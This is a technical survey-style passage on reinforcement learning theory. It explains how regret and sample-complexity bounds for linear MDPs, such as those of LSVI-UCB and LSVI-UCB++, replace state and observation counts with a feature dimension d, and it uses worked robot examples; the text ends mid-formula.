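# Linear MDPs and Linear POMDPs: Reinforcement Learning Bounds That Do Not Depend on the Number of States or Observations

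## What state and observation counts cost, and what a linear feature model is

Reinforcement learning is the part of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward in the long run. In each round, the agent takes an action, its surroundings change, and it receives a numerical reward. A central theoretical question is how many rounds the agent needs. For the oldest and best understood models, the answer grows with the number of distinct situations, or states, that the agent can meet. When the agent sees its state only through imperfect sensors, the answer also depends on the number of possible sensor readings. Both counts are astronomically large in most practical problems, so the classical guarantees are true but useless there. Since about 2019, theorists have found conditions under which a much smaller number d, the length of a list of features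 that describes each state, can replace these counts in the guarantees.

### States, actions and values

The standard model is the Markov decision process, or MDP. In its episodic form, the agent plays episodes of H steps each, with S states and A actions. At step h it sees the state s, picks an action a, receives a reward rₕ(s, a) between 0 and 1, and moves to a next state s′ with probability Pₕ(s′ | s, a). The function Pₕ is called the transition kernel, and it may differ from step to step. "Markov" means that the probability of the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones. The agent does not know Pₕ at the start.

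Suppose a delivery robot moves around a floor of 100 cells, with four possible moves and 20 steps per episode, so S = 100, A = 4 and H = 20. One cell holds a charging dock. The robot receives a reward of 1 for each step it spends on the dock and 0 for every other step, and it stays on the dock once it arrives. From the neighbouring cell, the move "forward" reaches the dock with probability 0.8 and otherwise leaves the robot where it was.

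A policy π is a rule that names an action for every state and step. Its value function Vₕ^π(s) is the expected total reward from step h to the end of the episode, for an agent that is in state s at step h and follows π. The action-value function Qₕ^π(s, a) is the same quantity for an agent that first takes action a and follows π afterwards. The best achievable values, V⋆ and Q⋆, obey the Bellman equation:

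Qₕ⋆(s, a) = rₕ(s, a) + Σₛ′ Pₕ(s′ | s, a) Vₕ₊₁⋆(s′),  Vₕ⋆(s) = maxₐ Qₕ⋆(s, a),

where all values after step H are zero. Anyone who knows the kernels can solve this backwards from the last step. For the cell next to the dock, the value is 0 at the last step, because the robot has no time left to get there. One step earlier it is 0.8 × 1 = 0.8. One step earlier still it is 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 1.76, since a success now buys two steps on the dock and a failure leaves the previous case. The best policy takes the action with the largest Q⋆ everywhere. All the difficulty for a learner lies in the unknown sum over s′.

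### When the state is hidden

A partially observable MDP, or POMDP, is an MDP in which the agent cannot see the state. At each step the agent receives only an observation o, which has probability 𝕆ₕ(o | s) when the hidden state is s. These probabilities form the emission kernel, which is called the emission matrix when written as a table with one row for each of the O possible observations and one column for each state. Belomestny, Gasnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning*, write the probability of a whole episode as a product of four kinds of factor: the starting state, the emissions, the transitions and the policy's choices. The policy's factors depend on past observations, and in some papers also on past actions, but never on the hidden state.

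Suppose the robot has lost its position and has a sensor that reports "door" with probability 0.9 beside a door and 0.2 beside a bare wall. If both places are equally likely initially, one "door" reading raises the probability of the door to 0.45/0.55, about 0.82. A second such reading from the same spot raises it to about 0.95. A good policy therefore has to use old readings as well as the latest one, and the number of possible histories multiplies with every step. The number of possible readings can also be large. A scanner with ten beams and eight distances per beam has 8¹⁰ possible outputs, so each column of the emission matrix has more than a billion entries. Hidden states also make learning harder in ways that don't depend on the size of the matrix. The first algorithm with a proof of efficient strategic exploration in this setting appeared only in 2020, in *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement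 Learning of Undercomplete POMDPs*, and it needs a condition on the emission matrix.

### Regret and sample complexity

Theorists measure a learner in two main ways. Regret adds up what the learner loses while it learns. If the agent plays policy πₖ in episode k, then after K episodes, or T = KH steps,

Regret(K) = Σₖ [V₁⋆(s₁) − V₁^πₖ(s₁)].

Sample complexity is the number of episodes after which the learner can output a policy whose value is within ε of the best, with probability at least 1 − δ. It does not include the reward lost during learning.

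When every episode starts from the same state or the same distribution of states, averaging turns a regret bound into a sample complexity bound. Suppose the regret is at most C√K. Then a policy picked at random from π₁, …, π_K has an expected shortfall of at most C/√K. By Markov's inequality, a nonnegative random quantity exceeds three times its mean with probability at most one third, so with probability at least 2/3 the chosen policy falls short by no more than 3C/√K. Setting this equal to ε gives K = 9C²/ε². *Is Q-learning Provably Efficient?* (Jin, Bubeck and colleagues, 2018) uses this step. To raise the success probability to 1 − δ, *Closing the Log Gap* (Zamir, Boone and colleagues, 2026) repeats the procedure about log(1/δ) times, estimates the value of each candidate and keeps the best. Because K grows with C², an extra factor in the regret bound is squared in the number of episodes.

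Converting a sample complexity bound back into a regret bound gives a weaker rate. A learner with sample complexity C/ε² can explore for that many episodes, losing up to H in each, and then play its ε-optimal policy for the rest of the K episodes. The total loss is about CH/ε² + εK, which grows as K^(2/3) under the best choice of ε, faster than √K. *Unifying PAC and Regret* (Dann, Lattimore and Brunskill, 2017) shows that in general no better conversion exists. It also studies a stricter notion of sample complexity, which counts all the episodes, over an endless run, in which the learner is more than ε worse than optimal. Low regret does not guarantee that this count is finite, because a learner with low regret may still play terrible episodes forever, but ever more rarely. The paper's own criterion, Uniform-PAC, bounds the count for all ε at once and implies a regret bound of the right √K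 order.

### The tabular rate

A problem is tabular when the learner treats each state and action as a separate item with no shared structure. When kernels may differ between steps, the best possible regret is of order √(H²SAT), or equivalently √(H³SAK), and the sample complexity is about SAH³/ε² episodes. For the robot, with ε = 1 out of a possible 20, this is 400 × 8,000 = 3.2 million episodes, ignoring constants. If the floor also has ten doors, each open or shut, the state must record all of them, so S grows by a factor of 1,024 and the number of episodes needed exceeds 3 billion.

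Most algorithms that reach this rate are optimistic, meaning that they act on the most favourable estimate the data allow. Azar, Osband and Munos (2017) introduced the template, UCBVI, in *Minimax Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*. UCBVI estimates the kernel by counting transitions, adds a bonus to the reward of every state-action pair, solves the Bellman equation with the estimated kernel and inflated rewards, and plays the resulting policy for one episode. If the learner has tried action a n times in state s at step h, the bonus is roughly σ/√n, where σ² is the variance of the value of the next state. The bonus makes rarely tried actions look attractive until the learner has tried them more often.

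The regret is about the sum of all bonuses that the learner collects. Over N visits to one combination (h, s, a), the bonuses add up to about σ√N. There are HSA combinations, so by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality the total is at most √(HSA · ΣNσ²), where the sum runs over all combinations. That sum is at most about KH², because the variances along one episode add up to order H², the variance of the episode's total reward. (Bounding each of the H variances by H² separately would give H³ per episode.) The resulting rate is √(H³SAK).

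The regret bound here grows only as √S, even though each row of the kernel contains S probabilities. Earlier algorithms that built confidence regions around whole rows had regret proportional to S. Azar and colleagues avoided this because the Bellman equation uses only one number per state-action pair, the expected value of the next state, and the error in one average does not depend on the number of states. Their own bound is √(HSAT), smaller by a factor of √H, because they assume the same kernel at every step and so have H times fewer distributions to learn.

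UCBVI reaches its optimal rate only after a warm-up of about S³AH³ episodes when kernels vary by step, which is 32 billion episodes for the robot without doors. *Settling the Sample Complexity of Online Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) removed the warm-up with a modified optimistic algorithm. The algorithm's regret is of order min{√(SAH³K), HK} for every K, up to logarithmic factors, where HK is the largest possible regret. In October 2026, Zamir and colleagues removed the logarithmic factors for large K, proving an expected regret of order √(H³SAK). Their bonus contains a logarithm that shrinks as visits accumulate. As a result, value estimates may fall below the true values, and most of the proof shows that this adds little regret.

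### Why no algorithm does better without structure

Domingues, Ménard and colleagues (2020) proved the matching lower bound in *Episodic Reinforcement Learning in Finite MDPs*, using a family of MDPs in which the agent searches for one good combination of choices among very many. The agent begins in a waiting state and may stay there for up to about a third of the episode. When it leaves, its actions take it down a tree to one of at least S/4 leaves. The action it takes at the leaf leads either to a good state, which gives reward 1 per step from a fixed point in the episode onward, or to a bad state, which gives no reward. Each outcome has probability 1/2, except that the good state is slightly more likely for a single combination of step, leaf and action.

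There are on the order of HSA combinations, and a trial of one gives no information about any other. The good state gives reward for a number of steps proportional to H, so an advantage of ε in total reward corresponds to a bias of only about ε/H in the coin. Telling such a coin from a fair one takes about H²/ε² tosses, so testing all the combinations takes about H³SA/ε². The same family of MDPs gives the regret bound. In the robot example, the tabular model allows cell 57 to have a slippery patch that no other cell has, and the robot can rule this out only by going there and testing every move.

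The number of samples grows with SA because the learner must gather information about SA unrelated distributions, not because distant states are hard to reach. Zhang and colleagues point out that the order SAH³/ε² stays the same for a learner with a simulator that returns a sample from any state-action pair on request. *Bellman Residual Bracketing* (Zurek and Chen, 2026) finds the exact order, including logarithms, for simulators in the discounted setting, where episodes never end and later rewards count for less. That order still includes the factor SA, and the lower bound matches it for learners that fix their sampling plan in advance. To need fewer samples, a learner must know that the distributions are related.

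### Kernels that factorise through d numbers

Suppose the robot's floor has three lifts, and every move ends in one of them. Move a from cell s leads into lift i with probability φᵢ(s, a), and lift i lets the robot out in cell s′ with probability μᵢ(s′). Then

P(s′ | s, a) = φ₁(s, a) μ₁(s′) + φ₂(s, a) μ₂(s′) + φ₃(s, a) μ₃(s′).

The kernel can be written as a matrix with one row for each of the 400 state-action pairs and one column for each of the 100 next cells. This matrix has 40,000 entries, but it is the product of a 400 × 3 matrix and a 3 × 100 matrix, so its rank is at most 3. In general, a feature map φ assigns a vector of d numbers to each state-action pair, and a kernel factorises through φ if every transition probability is the inner product of φ(s, a) with a vector μ(s′) that depends only on the next state. The matrix then has rank at most d, whatever its size. The weights in φ(s,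 a) are probabilities in the lift example, but in general they need not be. The model is called a linear MDP if φ is known and the reward is also linear in φ, and a low-rank MDP if the learner must find φ itself. A POMDP's emission matrix can factorise in the same way, which is how a bound can avoid depending on the number of observations O.

Counting unknowns does not yet explain why S should disappear. Even if the robot knows φ, the table of μ has 3 × 100 entries, and a larger floor has more. The explanation is again that the Bellman equation needs only expected next values. For any function V of the next state,

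Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) = Σᵢ φᵢ(s, a) wᵢ,  where wᵢ = Σₛ′ μᵢ(s′) V(s′).

For any V, d numbers w₁, …, w_d determine the expected next value at every state-action pair. The learner can therefore fit d coefficients per step instead of the SA separate averages a tabular learner estimates, and a visit to one pair improves the estimate for every pair with similar features.

Tabular problems are a special case. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2019) note in *Provably Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* that we can set d = SA and let φ(s, a) be the one-hot vector with a 1 in the position for (s, a) and 0 everywhere else. The vector μ(s′) then lists the original probabilities of moving to s′. Every finite MDP fits this form, so the assumption is meaningful only when d is much smaller than SA. A transition matrix with S columns has rank at most S, so every finite kernel also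 factorises through S features rather than SA. But those features are the transition probabilities themselves, which the learner does not know. How small d can be therefore depends on whether the features are known in advance.

### "Linear" does not mean linear motion

Linear MDPs are easy to confuse with linear-quadratic control, the classical engineering model in which the state is a vector, the next state is s′ = Fs + Ga plus random noise for fixed matrices F and G, and the cost is quadratic. In that model the next state is linear in the current state and action, apart from the noise, whereas in a linear MDP the probability of each next state is linear in the features. The states of a linear MDP need not be vectors. For example, the lifts may send the robot to any cell, and adding two cells together has no meaning.

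Neither model contains the other. In a linear system with Gaussian noise, the next state follows a bell curve whose centre moves with s. Over a continuous range of states, no finite set of fixed curves μᵢ can be mixed linearly to reproduce that curve at every position. Conversely, Jin and colleagues point out that the unknown part of a linear-quadratic system is a pair of finite matrices, whereas the unknown μ of a linear MDP can have infinitely many degrees of freedom when the state space is infinite. A learner cannot estimate all of μ in that case, so it must rely on the d coefficients needed for the Bellman equation.

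## Linear MDPs with known features: optimistic least squares

In the simplest feature model, the learner receives the feature map φ in advance and has to learn only the coefficients. Jin and colleagues gave the first algorithm for this case that runs in polynomial time, has polynomial regret and needs no simulator. They started from least-squares value iteration, a classical method that solves the Bellman equation by fitting one linear regression per step. They then added an exploration bonus from the theory of linear bandits, which are problems with one-step episodes and linear rewards. Using the Bellman equation matters because a bandit algorithm applied naively to longer episodes has regret that grows exponentially with H.

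### The assumption

An episodic MDP is a linear MDP with feature map φ if, for every step h, there exist a vector θₕ of d numbers and a list μₕ of d signed measures over the states such that, for every state s and action a,

Pₕ(· | s, a) = ⟨φ(s, a), μₕ(·)⟩  and  rₕ(s, a) = ⟨φ(s, a), θₕ⟩.

The learner knows φ but neither μₕ nor θₕ. The signed measures in μₕ may give negative weight to some states, since only the combination ⟨φ, μₕ⟩ has to be a probability distribution. To fix the scale, the definition also requires ‖φ(s, a)‖ ≤ 1, ‖θₕ‖ ≤ √d and ‖μₕ(𝒮)‖ ≤ √d, where μₕ(𝒮) lists the total masses of the d measures. In the lift example each measure is a probability distribution, so μₕ(𝒮) = (1, 1, 1), whose length is √3, the largest allowed when d = 3.

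The bound on total mass is slightly too weak when the measures have negative parts, because large positive and negative masses can cancel. The proofs require a bound on Σₛ′ μₕ(s′)V(s′) for every bounded function V. *Provably Efficient Concave Utility Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Lin, Magd and Vaswani, 2026) includes this stronger condition in the definition.

Transition probabilities sum to 1, so ⟨φ(s, a), μₕ(𝒮)⟩ = 1 for every state-action pair. All feature vectors of a linear MDP therefore lie on a single hyperplane. This restriction matters for lower bounds because the standard hard examples for linear bandits do not satisfy it.

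### Every policy has linear action values

The whole approach rests on one consequence of the assumption. Take any policy π and insert the two formulas into its Bellman equation:

Qₕ^π(s, a) = ⟨φ(s, a), θₕ⟩ + Σₛ′ ⟨φ(s, a), μₕ(s′)⟩ Vₕ₊₁^π(s′) = ⟨φ(s, a), wₕ^π⟩,

where wₕ^π = θₕ + Σₛ′ μₕ(s′) Vₕ₊₁^π(s′).

The vector wₕ^π does not depend on s or a, so Qₕ^π is linear in φ. The argument does not require π to be simple or Vₕ₊₁^π to be linear. The norm bounds give ‖wₕ^π‖ ≤ 2H√d.

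Suppose d = 2, φ(s, a) = (0.3, 0.7), θ = (1, 0), and the expected next value is 2 under the first base measure and 5 under the second. Then w = (1 + 2, 0 + 5) = (3, 5), and the action value is 0.3 · 3 + 0.7 · 5 = 4.4. A pair with features (0.9, 0.1) has value 0.9 · 3 + 0.1 · 5 = 3.2. Given the features, the numbers 3 and 5 determine the value of every pair at that step, even if the MDP has infinitely many states.

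### LSVI-UCB, line by line

Jin and colleagues' algorithm is LSVI-UCB, short for least-squares value iteration with upper confidence bounds. At the start of episode k, the learner has data from k − 1 past episodes. It works backwards from step h = H to h = 1, where Q is 0 after the last step, and performs three computations at each step.

First it forms the Gram matrix, which records the feature directions that past visits at step h have covered:

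Λₕ = λI + Σ_τ φ_τ φ_τᵀ,

where φ_τ is the feature vector of the pair visited at step h in episode τ, and λ = 1. Then it runs a ridge regression, that is, a least-squares fit with a small penalty on large coefficients. The target for episode τ is the reward received at step h plus the current estimate of the best value at the state that followed:

wₕ = Λₕ⁻¹ Σ_τ φ_τ [r_τ + maxₐ Qₕ₊₁(s′_τ, a)].

Finally it adds a bonus and caps the result at H, the largest possible total reward:

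Qₕ(s, a) = min{ wₕᵀφ(s, a) + β √(φ(s, a)ᵀ Λₕ⁻¹ φ(s, a)), H }.

After the backward pass, the learner plays the episode and, in each state it reaches, takes the action with the largest Qₕ. It evaluates Qₕ only at states it has visited, so it never has to list all the states.

The square root in the bonus is larger in feature directions where the learner has less data. Suppose nine past visits had features (1, 0) and no visit used the second feature. Then Λ has 10 and 1 on its diagonal, and the bonus is 0.32β for a pair with features (1, 0) but 0.71β for a pair with features (0.3, 0.7). After nine more visits, all with features (0, 1), the diagonal is (10, 10) and the second bonus drops to 0.24β, even if the learner has never visited a pair with those features. The inverse of φᵀΛ⁻¹φ, about 17 for this pair after these visits, acts as an effective number of samples in the direction φ. With one-hot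 features, Λ is diagonal with entries 1 + n, where n counts the visits to a pair, so the bonus takes the familiar tabular form β/√(1 + n).

### Why the regret stays small

The first step of the proof shows that the regression is accurate to within the bonus. Imagine for a moment that the next-step value function V used in the targets were fixed in advance. By linearity there is a true vector w̄ with r + PV = ⟨φ, w̄⟩, and each target equals φ_τᵀw̄ plus a noise term η_τ that has mean zero and size at most of order H. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives

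|φᵀwₕ − φᵀw̄| ≤ √(φᵀΛₕ⁻¹φ) · ( ‖Σ_τ φ_τ η_τ‖ + ‖w̄‖ ),

where the first norm in the bracket is weighted by Λₕ⁻¹, so ‖v‖² = vᵀΛₕ⁻¹v. A concentration inequality for such "self-normalised" sums bounds that norm by about H√d, up to logarithms, and the second is at most 2H√d. A bonus multiplier β of order H√d would therefore be enough.

But V is not fixed in advance. The learner computes Vₕ₊₁ from the later steps of the same episodes whose next states s′_τ serve as regression data at step h. If a past episode had an unusually lucky continuation after s′_τ, the estimate Vₕ₊₁(s′_τ) is too high at exactly that data point. The noise then no longer has mean zero. Jin and colleagues deal with this by proving the inequality for all value functions that the algorithm could ever produce. Each has the form

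V(s) = min{ maxₐ wᵀφ(s, a) + β√(φ(s, a)ᵀΛ⁻¹φ(s, a)), H },

so a vector of d numbers and a d × d matrix determine it. A finite grid that approximates every such function to within a small error needs about exp(d²) members, up to logarithms in the exponent. The union bound over the grid adds the logarithm of its size, about d², to the squared error, which was previously of order d. As a result β has to be of order dH instead of √d · H. This covering argument multiplies the regret by √d and the number of episodes by d.

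With that β, induction backward from the last step shows that the estimates are optimistic, meaning at least as large as the true optimal values. This holds at the last step because the bonus covers the regression error. If it holds at step h + 1, the regression targets at step h are high enough, and the bonus again covers the error. So V₁⋆(s₁) is at most the learner's estimate V₁(s₁), and the regret of an episode is at most the amount by which the learner overestimates the value of the policy it plays. That amount is at most the sum of 2β√(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ) along the episode, plus noise terms that add up to only about H√T over all episodes.

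It remains to add up the bonuses, and here the dimension enters for the second time. Write x_k for φ_kᵀΛ⁻¹φ_k, the squared unfamiliarity of the pair visited in episode k at a given step. Adding the visit to the Gram matrix multiplies its determinant by exactly 1 + x_k. The determinant starts at 1, and it can never exceed (1 + K)^d, because the matrix has d eigenvalues and none exceeds 1 + K. Since x ≤ 2 log(1 + x) for x between 0 and 1,

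Σ_k x_k ≤ 2 Σ_k log(1 + x_k) ≤ 2d log(1 + K).

This is the elliptical potential argument. The number of visits whose features point in directions that earlier visits have not covered is at most proportional to d. By Cauchy–Schwarz, the sum of √x_k over K episodes is then at most about √(dK).

Multiplying by H steps and by β, which is of order dH, gives a regret of

Õ(√(d³H⁴K)) = Õ(√(d³H³T)),

where Õ hides constants and logarithms. Two of the three factors of d come from β² and one from the potential. Neither S nor A appears. For a fixed initial state, the bound converts into about d³H⁴/ε² episodes for an ε-optimal policy. (Jin and colleagues write d³H³/ε² episodes, one factor of H fewer than their regret bound implies.)

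### Running time and rare updates

The slowest step is computing maxₐ Qₕ₊₁(s′_τ, a) for every past episode τ. Each maximum takes about d² operations per action, so the total running time is O(d²AKT), and the memory is O(d²H + dAT). Neither depends on the number of states, but both depend on the number of actions, which does not appear in the regret bound. The running time is also quadratic in the number of episodes, since T = KH and the learner redoes the regressions on all its data before every episode.

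Most of those recomputations are unnecessary. Wang, Zhou and Gu (2021) showed in *Provably Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation under Adaptivity Constraints* that about dH log T policy changes are enough to keep the regret at Õ(√(d³H³T)). The policy is recomputed only when the determinant at some step doubles. The determinant stays below (1 + K)^d, so it can double at most d log₂(1 + K) times at each of the H steps. Between doublings, the bonuses are out of date by at most a constant factor.

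Wang and colleagues also studied a stricter setting, in which the learner must choose when to update before it starts. Clinical trials are similar, since each phase treats a group of patients in parallel and researchers use the outcomes to design the next phase. With B equally long batches, the regret is Õ(√(d³H³T) + dHT/B), so about √(T/(dH)) batches are enough to keep it at Õ(√(d³H³T)). Their lower bound shows that the dependence on B is tight.

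### Removing a factor of √(dH)

The rate √(d³H⁴K) exceeds the best possible one by a factor of √(dH). He, Zhao and colleagues (2023) removed this factor in *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Linear Markov Decision Processes* with an algorithm called LSVI-UCB++, whose regret is Õ(d√(H³K)) for large enough K.

The factor √H comes from treating every transition as equally noisy. The concentration inequality behind LSVI-UCB uses only the range of the noise, which is of order H. In most states the value of the next state varies much less than that, and, as in the tabular analysis, the total variance along one episode is of order H² rather than H³. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Linear Mixture Markov Decision Processes* (2020) proved a sharper, Bernstein-type inequality for linear mixture MDPs, a related model in which the transition kernel is an unknown mixture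 of known kernels. For noise with standard deviation σ and range R, this inequality gives an error of order σ√d + R instead of R√d.

LSVI-UCB++ uses this by weighting the regression. Each past transition has weight 1/σ̄², where σ̄² is an upper estimate of the variance of the next value, so less noisy observations count more. The weighted noise has variance at most 1, and β only needs to be of order √d. The σ̄² sum to about H²K over all episodes, and the weighted elliptical potentials sum to about dH over the H steps. By Cauchy–Schwarz, the regret is then about √d · √(H²K) · √(dH) = d√(H³K).

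That β omits the extra factors of d that the covering argument adds. To justify this, He et al. split the learner's value function into the true optimal value function V⋆ and the remainder V − V⋆. Since V⋆ does not depend on the data, the inequality for a fixed function applies to it. The remainder does depend on the data and still needs a covering argument, but it shrinks as learning proceeds, so its errors become small even when multiplied by the extra factors of d. Azar, Osband and Munos used the same split for tabular problems in 2017.

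The variance of the remainder is also hard to bound, because the learner cannot observe V⋆. LSVI-UCB++ maintains a second, pessimistic value function that subtracts a bonus instead of adding one, and so stays below V⋆. The distance between the optimistic and pessimistic functions bounds the remainder. Since the algorithm fixes a transition's weight when it records the transition, this bound must also hold in all later episodes. He and colleagues ensure this by taking the minimum of the new and previous optimistic estimates and the maximum of the new and previous pessimistic ones, so the optimistic function never rises and the pessimistic one never falls.

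A minimum over K earlier formulas is a much more complicated function than a single formula, so it would require a larger grid for the remainder. The rare updates also limit this growth. The algorithm recomputes its value functions only when a determinant has doubled, so the minimum runs over about dH formulas, up to a logarithm, instead of K. Rare updates cut the running time as well, to Õ(d⁴H³AK), which is linear in the number of episodes.

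The order of these steps matters, as an error in an earlier proof shows. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2022) announced the same rate earlier, using a third, "over-optimistic" value function to keep the variance estimates valid. He and colleagues found an error in that proof, and its authors later repaired it by adopting the rare updates. He and colleagues also credit Agarwal, Jin and Zhang with independently reaching the near-optimal rate using a different algorithm.

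The full bound of He and colleagues is Õ(d√(H³K) + d⁷H⁸). The second term does not grow with K, but it is enormous.

### The matching lower bound

He and colleagues take the lower bound, of order d√(H³K), from *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Linear Mixture Markov Decision Processes*. A hard example for linear mixture MDPs need not be a linear MDP. The usual bandit examples have a related problem. They violate the condition ⟨φ, μ(𝒮)⟩ = 1, which is why Jin and colleagues had left the best dependence on d open. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Learning Infinite-horizon Average-reward MDPs* (2021) shows, for tasks that never end, that a few extra coordinates solve this problem, and its two-state hard example for mixtures is also a linear MDP with d + 1 features.

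A small version of such an example makes the factor d visible. Let there be a waiting state and a good state that pays 1 per step. In the waiting state an action is a list a of m signs, each +1 or −1, and it leads to the good state with probability δ + ⟨a, ν⟩, where every entry of the unknown vector ν is +Δ or −Δ. In the good state all actions are alike, and the agent stays there with probability 1 − δ. Up to scale, the features are

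- (a, 1, 0) for action a in the waiting state,
- (0, 0, 1) for every action in the good state.

The measures are μ(good) = (ν, δ, 1 − δ) and μ(waiting) = (−ν, 1 − δ, δ). Their sum is (0, 1, 1), whose inner product with each feature vector is 1, so the transition probabilities sum to 1.

The learner must find m signs, and each shifts the probability of heads in a coin flip by only Δ. If Δ is about 1/√K, a constant fraction of the signs remain uncertain after K flips. Each wrong sign lowers the expected reward by about 2Δ per attempt, so the total loss is about mΔK = m√K. Longer episodes multiply this by a power of H, as in the tabular lower bound.

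The factor d² remains even with a simulator. *Confident Approximate Policy Iteration for Efficient Local Planning in q^π-realizable MDPs* (2022) combines hard tabular MDPs with hard linear bandits to show that some linear MDPs require on the order of d²H³/α² simulator calls for accuracy α, even if the planner may query any state-action pair. The d² therefore comes from the number of samples needed to locate a direction in d-dimensional space, not from exploration. However, the small example above has 2^m actions, so it does not show that a problem with ten actions needs d².

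### How many episodes the rates imply

Take a problem with a million states, ten actions, ten steps per episode and 20 features, and ignore constants and logarithms.

| Method | Leading term of the regret | Episodes for an ε-optimal policy | For S = 10⁶, A = 10, H = 10, d = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best tabular algorithms | √(SAH³K) | SAH³/ε² | 10¹⁰/ε² |
| LSVI-UCB | √(d³H⁴K) | d³H⁴/ε² | 8 × 10⁷/ε² |
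| LSVI-UCB++ | d√(H³K) | d²H³/ε², if ε is tiny | 4 × 10⁵/ε² |

Linear structure reduces the tabular count by a factor of 125 with LSVI-UCB and 25,000 at the near-optimal rate. If the number of states rises to a billion, the tabular count grows a thousandfold and the other two stay the same.

The last row needs a strong reservation, because the additive term d⁷H⁸ means that the proven guarantee of LSVI-UCB++ also requires about 1.3 × 10¹⁷/ε episodes. For ε = 1, out of a possible total reward of 10, that is worse than the tabular count. The leading term is larger only when ε falls below 1/(d⁵H⁵), about 3 × 10⁻¹². The additive term may well overstate what the algorithm needs, since it comes from generous factors, such as d³, in the proof's variance estimates. Still, at any accuracy of practical interest, the older analysis of LSVI-UCB gives the better guarantee for this problem.

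At ε = 1, LSVI-UCB needs 8 × 10⁷ episodes, and the formula d²AKT gives a computing time of about 2.6 × 10²⁰ operations. If the learner updates its policy only when a determinant doubles, it makes at most about 5,300 updates, and the operation count drops to roughly 2 × 10¹⁶.

The comparison reverses when the features do not compress anything, and the linear bounds become worse than the tabular one. A tabular problem is a linear MDP with d = SA and one-hot features. The regret of LSVI-UCB is then √(S³A³H⁴K), which is SA√H times the tabular rate, and the near-optimal rate becomes SA√(H³K), still √(SA) times too large. For the delivery robot, with 400 state-action pairs and 20 steps, LSVI-UCB's bound requires about 10¹³ episodes, while the tabular bound requires 3.2 million. The linear bounds are larger because the linear analysis needs a confidence statement for every direction in d-dimensional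 space, which adds a factor of √d. A tabular learner needs only SA separate confidence intervals, and requiring them all to hold at once adds a logarithmic factor. In the million-state example, LSVI-UCB's bound requires fewer episodes than the tabular bound only if d is below 100.

### How much the assumption excludes

A linear MDP with d features has transition kernels of rank at most d, and many simple environments have a much higher rank. Suppose a robot moves along a corridor of 100 cells, and the move "forward" succeeds with probability 0.8 and otherwise leaves it where it was. The transition matrix for this move has 0.2 on the diagonal, except for a 1 in the last corner, and 0.8 beside the diagonal. The matrix is triangular with no zeros on the diagonal, so its rank is 100. Any linear model of the corridor therefore needs at least 100 features, although two numbers describe the motion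 completely.

Information that persists also requires a large d. Suppose we add the ten doors from the tabular example, and each stays open or shut throughout the episode. Transitions from two different door configurations never lead to the same state, so the corresponding rows of the kernel are linearly independent. The doors alone force d ≥ 1,024, and together with the corridor they force d ≥ 102,400, the full number of states. The assumption therefore suits environments such as the floor with three lifts, where the next state depends on the current one only through a few numbers, but not environments where much of the state persists.

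The kernel does not have to be exactly linear. Jin and colleagues call an MDP ζ-approximately linear if every transition distribution lies within total variation distance ζ of a linear form, and every reward within ζ. (The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any one event.) LSVI-UCB then has regret

Õ(√(d³H³T) + ζdHT),

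provided that the multiplier β grows over time by an extra term of about ζH√(kd) in episode k. The learner must therefore know a bound on ζ. The extra term is necessary for the proof because model errors, unlike noise, can all point in the same direction and need not average out.

Dividing the second term of the regret by the number of episodes gives about ζdH², and the bound on the learned policy's shortfall cannot fall below this floor however much data the learner collects. With d = 20 and H = 10, the floor is 2,000ζ. Guaranteeing a shortfall below 1 therefore requires ζ below 0.0005. If ζ is above 0.005, the floor exceeds 10, the largest possible total reward, and the guarantee is trivial. A learner can add features to reduce ζ, but the first term of the regret then grows as d^(3/2).

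### What d costs in newer settings

Recent work studies stronger goals than low regret against a fixed reward function, and the power of d in the bounds depends on the goal. One such goal is lower regret on easy problems. If the best action in every state beats every worse one by at least a gap Δ, regret can grow with log K instead of √K. *Understanding Gap-Dependent Regret for Optimism-Based Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) proves that, once K is large enough, every algorithm has an expected regret of at least order dH³ log K/Δ on some linear MDP. The upper bound for LSVI-UCB++ also scales with H³ but is larger by a factor of d, and it is not known which bound is tight.

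Known regret bounds are larger when an adversary may change the rewards from one episode to the next. For this setting, *Introducing Feedback Delays to Non-Delayed Adversarial MDPs* (2026) obtains a regret of Õ(d³H⁴√K) with high probability, which grows as d³ rather than the d of the near-optimal rate for fixed rewards. This is still a large improvement on the only earlier high-probability bound without a simulator, which grew as K^(4/5), needed an extra assumption about exploration, and came from an algorithm that keeps a weight for each of K^O(dH²) policies, far too many to run.

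Regret bounds can also avoid polynomial dependence on the horizon H, but with higher powers of the dimension d. *Horizon-Free Regret for Linear Markov Decision Processes* (2024) treats episodes whose total reward is bounded, however long they last. It proves a regret bound of Õ(d^5.5 √K + d^6.5), in which H appears only inside logarithms. When total reward is at most 1, LSVI-UCB++ has rate d√(HK), so the horizon-free bound is smaller only when H exceeds d⁹, or about 5 × 10¹¹ steps for d = 20. The result is of theoretical interest because it shows that long episodes are not inherently harder for linear MDPs, even though their transition kernels can have infinitely many unknown parameters.

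Lin and colleagues studied goals that no reward function can express, such as visiting all states as evenly as possible or matching a human expert's pattern of visits. In these problems the objective is a concave function of the occupancy measure, which gives the probability that a policy visits each state-action pair at each step. Their algorithm repeatedly takes the gradient of the objective at the current policy's occupancy measure, treats it as a reward function and improves the policy for that reward.

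The artificial reward of a state-action pair depends on how often the policy visits that pair, so the d coefficients that suffice for ordinary action values are not enough, and the learner has to estimate the measures μ. In a linear MDP, the probability of being in state s at step h is ⟨ω, μ(s)⟩, where ω is the average feature vector at the previous step. Lin and colleagues estimate μ(s) by a ridge regression whose target is 1 if the next state was s and 0 otherwise. The estimate is zero for every state the learner has not reached, so the memory grows with the number of observed transitions and not with S.

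Their guarantee needs about

H⁴ [G² d(d² + d_Π) + L² d⁶(d² + d_Π)] / ε²

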